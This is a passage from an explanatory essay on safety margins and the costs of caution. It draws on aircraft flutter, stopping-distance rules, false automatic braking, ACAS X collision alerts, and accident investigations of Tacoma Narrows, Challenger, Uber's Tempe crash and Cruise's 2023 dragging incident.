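Engineers have tried to supplement damping trends, which Tech Briefs calls "traditional, but unreliable", with other information. Tech Briefs describes a NASA tool, the flutterometer, that predicts unstable conditions from the current test point to help engineers choose the next one. The tool combines flight data with a theoretical model, so it can predict a change that has not yet appeared in the measurements, if the model includes that change. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compared the tool with four methods that use only flight data, on a test wing flown for the purpose. Until then, engineers had demonstrated the methods mainly on simulated data.

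An aircraft can sometimes survive crossing its flutter speed. With a damping ratio of −0.02, a vibration grows by about 13% per cycle. At five cycles per second, it doubles every 1.1 s, so a pilot who notices at once may be able to slow down before the structure breaks. With stronger negative damping, there may not be enough time. The point of no return therefore lies beyond the flutter speed, by an amount that depends on how violent the flutter is and how quickly the aircraft can slow down.

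Engineers can also raise the limit. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) report that NASA flew its experimental X-56A aircraft beyond its flutter speed by using active feedback control to suppress the vibration. The aircraft can then fly faster, but it depends on the control system to keep it from breaking apart.

### Stopping within the distance seen to be clear

Drivers usually have no instrument that measures the distance to a point of no return, so road authorities give them a rule. Rule 126 of Britain's Highway Code (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*) says that drivers should be able to "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". Rule 235 repeats this for fog and warns that the rear lights of the vehicle in front can give a false sense of security. The Hong Kong Transport Department gives drivers the same rule and tells them to go much more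 slowly on wet roads or in mist.

The rule ties speed to lookahead. A driver with reaction time t who can see a distance D and brake at a rate *a* must keep the speed v low enough that

v × t + v²/2a ≤ D.

The table gives the highest speeds that satisfy this for a driver with a reaction time of 1 s.

| Clear distance | Dry road (braking at 6 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 78 km/h |
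| 60 m | 77 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 30 m | 50 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 15 m | 31 km/h | 25 km/h |

The words "well within" add a margin for worn tyres or slow reactions. A driver who follows the rule has the same guarantee as a controller that must end every plan at a standstill.

However, the road a driver sees as clear must also stay clear. On a single-track road, an oncoming car may be travelling along the same stretch. If both drivers see each other when they are 60 m apart and brake equally hard, each has only 30 m to stop in, so the safe speed on a dry road falls from 77 to 50 km/h.

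Railways often cannot use this rule, because a fast train needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Signal engineers extend the lookahead by placing a warning signal at least a braking distance before the signal at which the train may have to stop, so the driver can start braking before the stop signal is visible.

### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) slows or stops a car when the driver seems about to hit something. If it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, it endangers the traffic behind.

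The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several automatic emergency braking systems. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. The agency reviewed 347 reports that may relate to false braking. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. According to Daimler, most false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 mph. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers an estimated 295,125 Honda cars and lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injured people.

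A better detector can reduce false braking by AEB without giving up protection. Some of the Daimler trucks had a different supplier's system, and NHTSA found a significantly lower rate of claims for that system on trucks of the same models and years.

Most of the "phantom braking" that Tesla drivers reported came from cruise control or other driver assistance, not from AEB. NHTSA's investigation of this braking, described in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 s at highway speed, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, but stressed that it had not ruled out a defect.

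Complaints show that a problem occurs and what it looks like, but their number is a poor measure of how often it occurs. In the Tesla case, complaints rose around the time of a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. They fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after Tesla changed its software. The fall may reflect the software change, fading publicity or both.

The benefit of AEB is easier to measure because many vehicles lack it. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports on a study that matched manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. AEB cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by about half.

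A rough calculation compares the crashes AEB prevents with those false braking causes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers on city streets in four US metropolitan areas have about 0.43 police-reported crashes per million miles in which they run into the vehicle ahead. If each of the 295,125 Hondas drove 10,000 miles a year at that rate, halving it would prevent about 630 crashes a year. NHTSA knew of three crashes from false braking. Even if only one in a hundred such crashes reached the agency, the total would be 300 over several years. The city rate probably overstates crashes on freeways, but the gap is wide enough that AEB would still prevent many more crashes than it causes.

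By contrast, the results of a field test without a comparison group can look stronger than they are. NHTSA followed 150 trucks with collision avoidance systems for a year. In over 3 million miles, the researchers found no rear-end crashes of the kind the systems should prevent. But at the city drivers' rate of 0.43 per million miles, trucks without these systems would be expected to have about 1.3 such crashes in 3 million miles, with a 28% chance of having none. Zero crashes in that distance is also compatible with a true rate of up to 1 per million miles, at 95% confidence. The test was better suited to studying what triggers the systems, and the researchers sampled 6,000 activations to do that.

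Regulators have tried to limit both kinds of error. The AEB standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024 requires cars to avoid collisions in set tests and also limits false activation. It gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that litigation and a government freeze had made it uncertain whether the standard would take effect, and in what form.

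### Cautious cars and the drivers behind them

Driverless taxis are a test of whether a cautious car causes crashes by surprising other drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these, moving in 13 and yielding to someone in six.

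If a car almost never causes a crash, other people's mistakes will cause nearly all the crashes it still has, even if such crashes are no more frequent than before. The figure of 48 out of 78 therefore doesn't show whether caution is dangerous. Finding out requires crash rates per mile and a comparison with other drivers.

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They read the company's crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

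| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The last two rows count only crashes between two vehicles. Being hit from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of the human drivers', although Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower per mile. Its share was higher because Waymo's rate of other crashes was lower by an even larger percentage. The interval for the difference in the rate of being hit from behind just includes no difference, so the data don't prove that Waymos are hit less often, but they don't suggest that Waymos are hit more often either.

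The comparison with human drivers has weaknesses. Deciding which crashes someone would have reported takes judgement, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymos may also drive on different streets and at different times from most people. The main weakness is that the study doesn't compare Waymo with a slightly less cautious version of the same software, which might be hit even less often. To measure the downside of caution itself, a company would have to run both versions on the same streets.

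Individual reports can still show how caution goes wrong. Understanding AI found that in nearly all the crashes a Waymo may have contributed to, the car had stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In one case it had stopped in a freeway lane, which is an unsafe place to stop, like the level crossing in the earlier example. A designer who uses stopping as the backup manoeuvre therefore also has to check where the car will end up.

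### How an airliner decides when to warn

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. It can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, estimates that at least 25,000 aircraft have the established version, TCAS II.

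TCAS II bases its alerts on the estimated time until two aircraft are closest, and its lookahead is a fixed time for a given setting. With a threshold of 25 s, it would warn at 5 km if the aircraft were closing at 200 m/s, and at 10 km if they were closing at 400 m/s. Its fixed rules can trigger alerts when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway.

The newer ACAS X replaces these rules with a table that engineers calculate in advance:

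1. They build a statistical model of how aircraft are likely to move.
2. They assign costs to outcomes, with a very high cost for a collision and smaller costs for alerts, reversed instructions and other disruptions.
3. Using dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from later moments to earlier ones, they calculate which action has the lowest expected cost in each situation. Doing nothing is one of the options.
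4. In flight, the system estimates the probabilities of the aircraft's current positions and speeds about once a second, and uses the table to find the best action.

In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. Two aircraft have a 5% chance of being on a collision course, and an alert now would fail to prevent 2% of collisions. The expected penalty of alerting now is 10 + 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 11. After 5 s, the system can determine whether the aircraft are on a collision course. If an alert would still work equally well then, the expected penalty of waiting is only 0.05 × (10 + 1,000 × 0.02) = 1.5, because 95% of the time no alert is needed. But if an alert 5 s later would fail half the time, the expected penalty of waiting is 25.5, so the system should alert at once. The two expected penalties are equal when a late alert fails 21% of the time.

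ACAS X makes the same trade-off as the optimal-margin model, but it can also wait to learn more before deciding. Waiting is worthwhile only while an escape is still likely to work. ACAS X can therefore issue fewer alerts without generally reducing safety, by delaying or withholding the least important ones.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, with TCAS II in simulations. Engineers used radar data from over 12 million flight hours to generate close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion hours, then ran both systems on those encounters. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories. It improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advisories, and by about 47% when one of the two pilots did not. The global aviation body ICAO similarly expects about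 20% fewer near mid-air collisions.

These percentages apply to a small remaining risk. In simulations of US traffic, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found that when both aircraft have TCAS II and both pilots respond, the risk of a near mid-air collision is 1.59% of what it would be without the system. Cutting that by a fifth would remove another 0.3% of the original risk.

ACAS Xa also did worse in some ways. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, though the difference was much smaller than ACAS Xa's overall advantage. ACAS Xa issued advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from them. It still recommended monitoring the system in service, since future traffic could contain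 risks that the simulated encounters lacked. European rules have allowed ACAS Xa since March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft would use it.

### When people stop listening

Unneeded warnings can also make people less willing to act on real ones. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers built prototype collision avoidance systems for aircraft that worked in staged encounters. EUROCONTROL's guide reports that in busy airspace these would have raised so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped trusting them. Designers of later TCAS versions shrank the protected zone around each aircraft and cut nuisance alerts at low altitude.

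A warning system's protection depends on both how many dangers it catches and how often people respond. Suppose one system warns of 97% of dangerous encounters, but pilots tired of false alarms follow only 80% of its warnings. They then respond to about 78% of the dangers. With a quieter system that catches 85% of dangers and whose warnings pilots follow 95% of the time, they respond to about 81%. The quieter system protects better whenever its response rate is more than about 1.14 times (97/85) that of the other system.

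A driver who switches a system off loses all of its protection. If a more sensitive version of AEB prevented 55% of rear-end crashes instead of 50%, but 15% of drivers switched it off, it would prevent only 47% across the fleet.

Unclear instructions, as well as false alarms, can make people respond badly. An earlier version of TCAS II told pilots to "adjust vertical speed" when they needed to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL's guide cites a study that found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite. The next version told them to "level off". This more cautious instruction sometimes requires a stronger manoeuvre than necessary, but it made a correct response more likely because it is harder to misunderstand.

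The simulations of ACAS Xa don't account for any effect that fewer alerts might have on pilots' trust, because each simulated pilot either follows a standard response or doesn't respond at all. If real pilots respond more readily when unnecessary advisories become rarer, the safety gain will be larger in service than in simulation.

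## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators study systems that exceeded their limits, which simulations and service records rarely describe. They can often establish where the limit lay, who could have known and how much margin was left. In each of the four accidents described here, the designers or managers believed they had a margin or a safe fallback.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940

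On 7 November 1940, the main span of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 40 mph, four months after the bridge opened. The state transportation department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* describes engineers' shock that the most modern suspension bridge could fail in "a relatively light wind".

Engineers stiffen the deck of a suspension bridge with trusses or girders so that it doesn't bend too much under traffic. In the early twentieth century, deflection theory, a new method of calculation, showed that the cables of a long, heavy bridge provide much of this stiffness. Designers could therefore save steel by making the deck shallower. These bridges stood, which encouraged designers to make decks shallower still.

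| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth of trusses or girders | Depth to span | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx–Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 1:350 | 1:72 |

Each successful bridge confirmed that the theory worked for traffic and steady wind. Designers treated wind as a steady sideways push proportional to the square of the wind speed, so a deck strong enough for a steady 100 mph wind has a safety factor of more than 6 at 40 mph. But the deck at Tacoma failed through a vibration much like the flutter of an aircraft wing. Whether such a vibration starts depends on the deck's stiffness, shape and damping. The standard calculation did not cover it, so the bridge had no margin against it despite a large margin against steady wind.

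The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate, and they published their findings in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941). According to a summary on the blog The Weaker Party (2024), they found that the principal cause was the bridge's flexibility, that its solid girders and deck acted like an aerofoil, and that engineers understood little about the aerodynamic forces involved.

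The deck of the Tacoma Narrows bridge had moved up and down in the wind since its construction, which people could see was unusual. According to The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows bridge*, engineers did not think this motion threatened the structure. They tried to damp it with extra cables and hydraulic buffers, and a team at the University of Washington tested models to find a better remedy. The twisting that destroyed the bridge began only on the last morning, about an hour before the collapse, which left time to clear the bridge but not to save it.

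The case shows that the success of stiffer, wider bridges was poor evidence about a narrow, flexible one, because reducing the stiffness introduced a danger that the theory left out. This does not mean that engineers should never reduce a margin, since they used the same theory to save steel on bridges that are still standing.

### The space shuttle *Challenger*, 1986

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Once the boosters were burning, the crew could neither shut them down nor escape, so the accident could only have been prevented before ignition.

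Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. On one flight in 1985, gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. In a laboratory test, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. NASA officials concluded that the seal had "a safety factor of three".

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected this use of the term "safety factor". The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred." Feynman compared the damage to a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge under its expected load. The bridge has not collapsed, but its design has failed, and the uncracked two thirds of the beam is not a safety factor.

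The argument depends on how well the engineers understood the damage. Erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, and nobody could explain why, so they could not rely on it stopping at a third of the radius and leaving the other two thirds as a reserve. NASA predicted erosion with a formula fitted to data on a similar material. Feynman points out that some of the data were twice the fitted values. That error alone could turn a predicted erosion of one third into two thirds, leaving a safety factor of only 1.5 for unpredictable gas jets and everything else. Gas had also leaked past rings that had not eroded through, so the depth of erosion did not measure the whole danger.

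Officials also cited the success of earlier flights. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew. The chance of such a record was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so it hardly helped to decide between the two estimates. The damaged rings were much more informative than the number of safe landings, but officials used the landings to explain away the damage.

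Feynman found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failure. NASA later applied this rule to separate components, including a pump whose turbine blades were cracking. The earliest known crack appeared in a blade set after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that time, as the rule required, would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375.

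The justification was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that was 1,900. Feynman replied that two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some later tests produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Finally, NASA redefined failure as a complete fracture rather than a crack, and under that definition no blade had failed.

Feynman conceded that this last step might be justified. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and no blade had broken off, so regular inspection might be enough. But there was no evidence that cracks always grow slowly enough for this to work. Each change in the rule reduced the original margin, and the lack of a disaster became the reason for the next change.

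### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car detected.

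| Seconds before impact | What the system concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, either stationary or driving in the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, first stationary and then moving along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
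| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency | Suppressed braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | Still an emergency | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also couldn't assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who wasn't at a crosswalk.

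Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the allowed braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

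These limits meant that the car had to start braking earlier to stop in time. The police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At nearly 45 mph, it could then stop in about 22 m, so braking had to begin 1.1 s before impact. With a limit of 7 m/s², it had to begin 1.4 s before. Because braking also had to build up gradually, the car needed 2.1 s and 42 m to stop short of her. These figures don't account for delays in the brakes or the chance that she would have walked clear of a slowing car.

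The system had detected her 3.5 s before the earliest of these deadlines, but recognised the danger only 1.2 s before impact. Its sensor range was therefore sufficient, but its useful lookahead was too short. With 1.2 s left, the car could no longer stop within its own braking limits, although harder braking might still have stopped it or made the collision much less severe.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up, meant to prevent abrupt movements, mattered more in this case than the one-second delay. If the car had started to brake at 1.2 s within its original limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, instead of the actual 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

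Uber relied on the human operator as its safety margin. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and was looking down from about 6 s until 1 s before impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the system gave no alarm when it began to suppress braking, and its warning came 0.2 s before impact, too late for a human to react.

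Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

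The fear of needless braking was reasonable. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing braking can make technical sense in a system under development. It criticizes Uber for giving up braking as a safeguard without making sure that another would work.

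After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph. The lower speed also restored some margin, because at 25 mph, with the faster build-up of braking, the car needs to begin braking only about 1 s before impact.

### Cruise's driverless car in San Francisco, 2023

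On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the events, and filed the report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

The first of two chances to prevent harm came before the taxi hit her. To avoid contact, the taxi had to begin braking at least 0.78 s before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. It sent the command to brake only 0.25 s before impact and was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it.

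Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the robotaxi could have treated the pedestrian's earlier collision with a Nissan as a sign of danger, without knowing where she would land. The Nissan hit her 2.9 s before the taxi did, in full view of the taxi's cameras. The taxi's software did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, although its own predictions of their paths were consistent with one.

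The taxi had a second chance after it stopped. It only had to stay where it was, but about 0.05 s later it began to move again. It dragged her about 20 ft at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the unusual rotation of one wheel put it into a degraded mode. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 ft.

Moving off was part of the taxi's programmed response to a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where and how hard. Two errors led to the wrong choice:

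- The sensors used to locate the collision could see only the pedestrian's raised leg just before impact. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, for which the response was to pull over. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.
- The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop. But its map marked the edge of the lane wrongly, so it looked for a place further on.

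Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. Pulling over usually protects the car's occupants and other traffic, but here it put the person underneath the car in serious danger.

A better rule would account for the car's uncertainty about its situation. Suppose that dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute while a remote operator checks the cameras. Waiting is better whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 1 in 10,000. The taxi had just hit an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian, so the chance was far higher. Remote staff connected within 5 s of the impact, but the taxi had not waited for them.

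Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make them move on quickly. If so, the case would resemble Uber's, because in both cases stopping was a frequent, visible nuisance while the danger of not stopping was rare. But the reports do not establish why Cruise chose this design. The company later changed the software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary.

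### What more caution would have changed

More caution would have required different changes in each case. At Tacoma, stronger cables or girders would have helped only if they also made the deck stiffer or changed its response to wind. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 ft deep. Its designers tested models in a wind tunnel.

NASA could have kept its original standard, under which any erosion of a seal was a fault. It would then have had to stop flying until it understood the damage or redesigned the joint. After the accident, the shuttle did not fly for 32 months. The expense of stopping created pressure to accept damage as normal, and that expense grew as more flights depended on the shuttle.

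For Uber, more caution meant braking earlier and more often for hazards that might not exist. Better classification or a lower speed would have reduced the conflict between braking early enough and braking unnecessarily. A more attentive operator would also have helped, but Uber could not count on constant attention from someone who had little to do for most of a trip.

At Cruise, a stronger preference for pulling over, the supposedly safe action, would have made matters worse. Designers especially worried about blocking traffic might have had the car pull over after even more kinds of collision. Always staying put would not be safe either, as the earlier examples of the level crossing and the freeway lane show. The car's method for choosing between the two must still work after a collision has blocked a sensor or invalidated the map.

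People who have let a safety margin shrink because of past success need a fixed standard that they cannot relax merely because nothing has gone wrong. When designers give up a margin for comfort, they need to show that another safeguard covers the danger. Neither remedy helps if designers are wrong about which action is safe.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Because accident reports cover only cases that ended badly, these four can't show whether a stricter policy would have been worth its cost.

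Feynman studied the space shuttle's main engines to find out whether NASA's weaknesses extended beyond the boosters. The engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but he found the same gradual loosening of rules, which is evidence that the habit was not limited to the part that failed. However, no shuttle was ever lost to a main engine, so the example also shows that an organisation can reason badly about a safety margin without an accident following.

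*Challenger* launched in near-freezing weather, and investigators could compare earlier shuttle flights with and without damage. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

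Before the launch, managers looked for a pattern only among the flights with damage. Those flights had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter. Nearly all the undamaged flights had taken place in warm weather. Including them would have revealed the pattern, so leaving them out hid the danger rather than exaggerating it.

Uber's earlier record is less informative, because it was compatible with both a safe system and a very dangerous one. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so cars fifty times as deadly would still have had about a 70% chance of completing those trips without killing anyone.

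NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians, of which five ended in a collision and three in an injury. These figures show that the cars usually avoided pedestrians, but not how often pulling over after a collision was harmless or useful, which a designer would need to know to judge whether it is a good default.

After the accident, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. One accident isn't enough to determine which rate is right, but even at the lower rate, a large fleet would regularly cause injuries.

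Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. They know which warning mattered, but the people involved saw it among many others. Hindsight weakens the Tacoma case most, because engineers in 1940 had no accepted way to calculate when the deck would start to twist. It also weakens any claim that Cruise's car should have predicted exactly where the Nissan would throw the pedestrian.

It weakens Feynman's objection much less. Engineers had recorded the erosion before the flight, and inferring a safety factor from it would have been just as mistaken if *Challenger* had landed safely. Uber had also written its braking rules before the crash and trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Moving a car after it has hit what may be a pedestrian is dangerous whether or not anyone knows how the pedestrian got there.

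There is more reason to doubt the proposed remedies than the diagnoses. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with later software and found that the car would have braked more than 4 s before impact. Cruise said that its update would have prevented the dragging. Engineers who know every detail of an accident can usually design a system that avoids it, so these findings are weak evidence that the new software would prevent other accidents, which may begin in states that nobody has thought to simulate.
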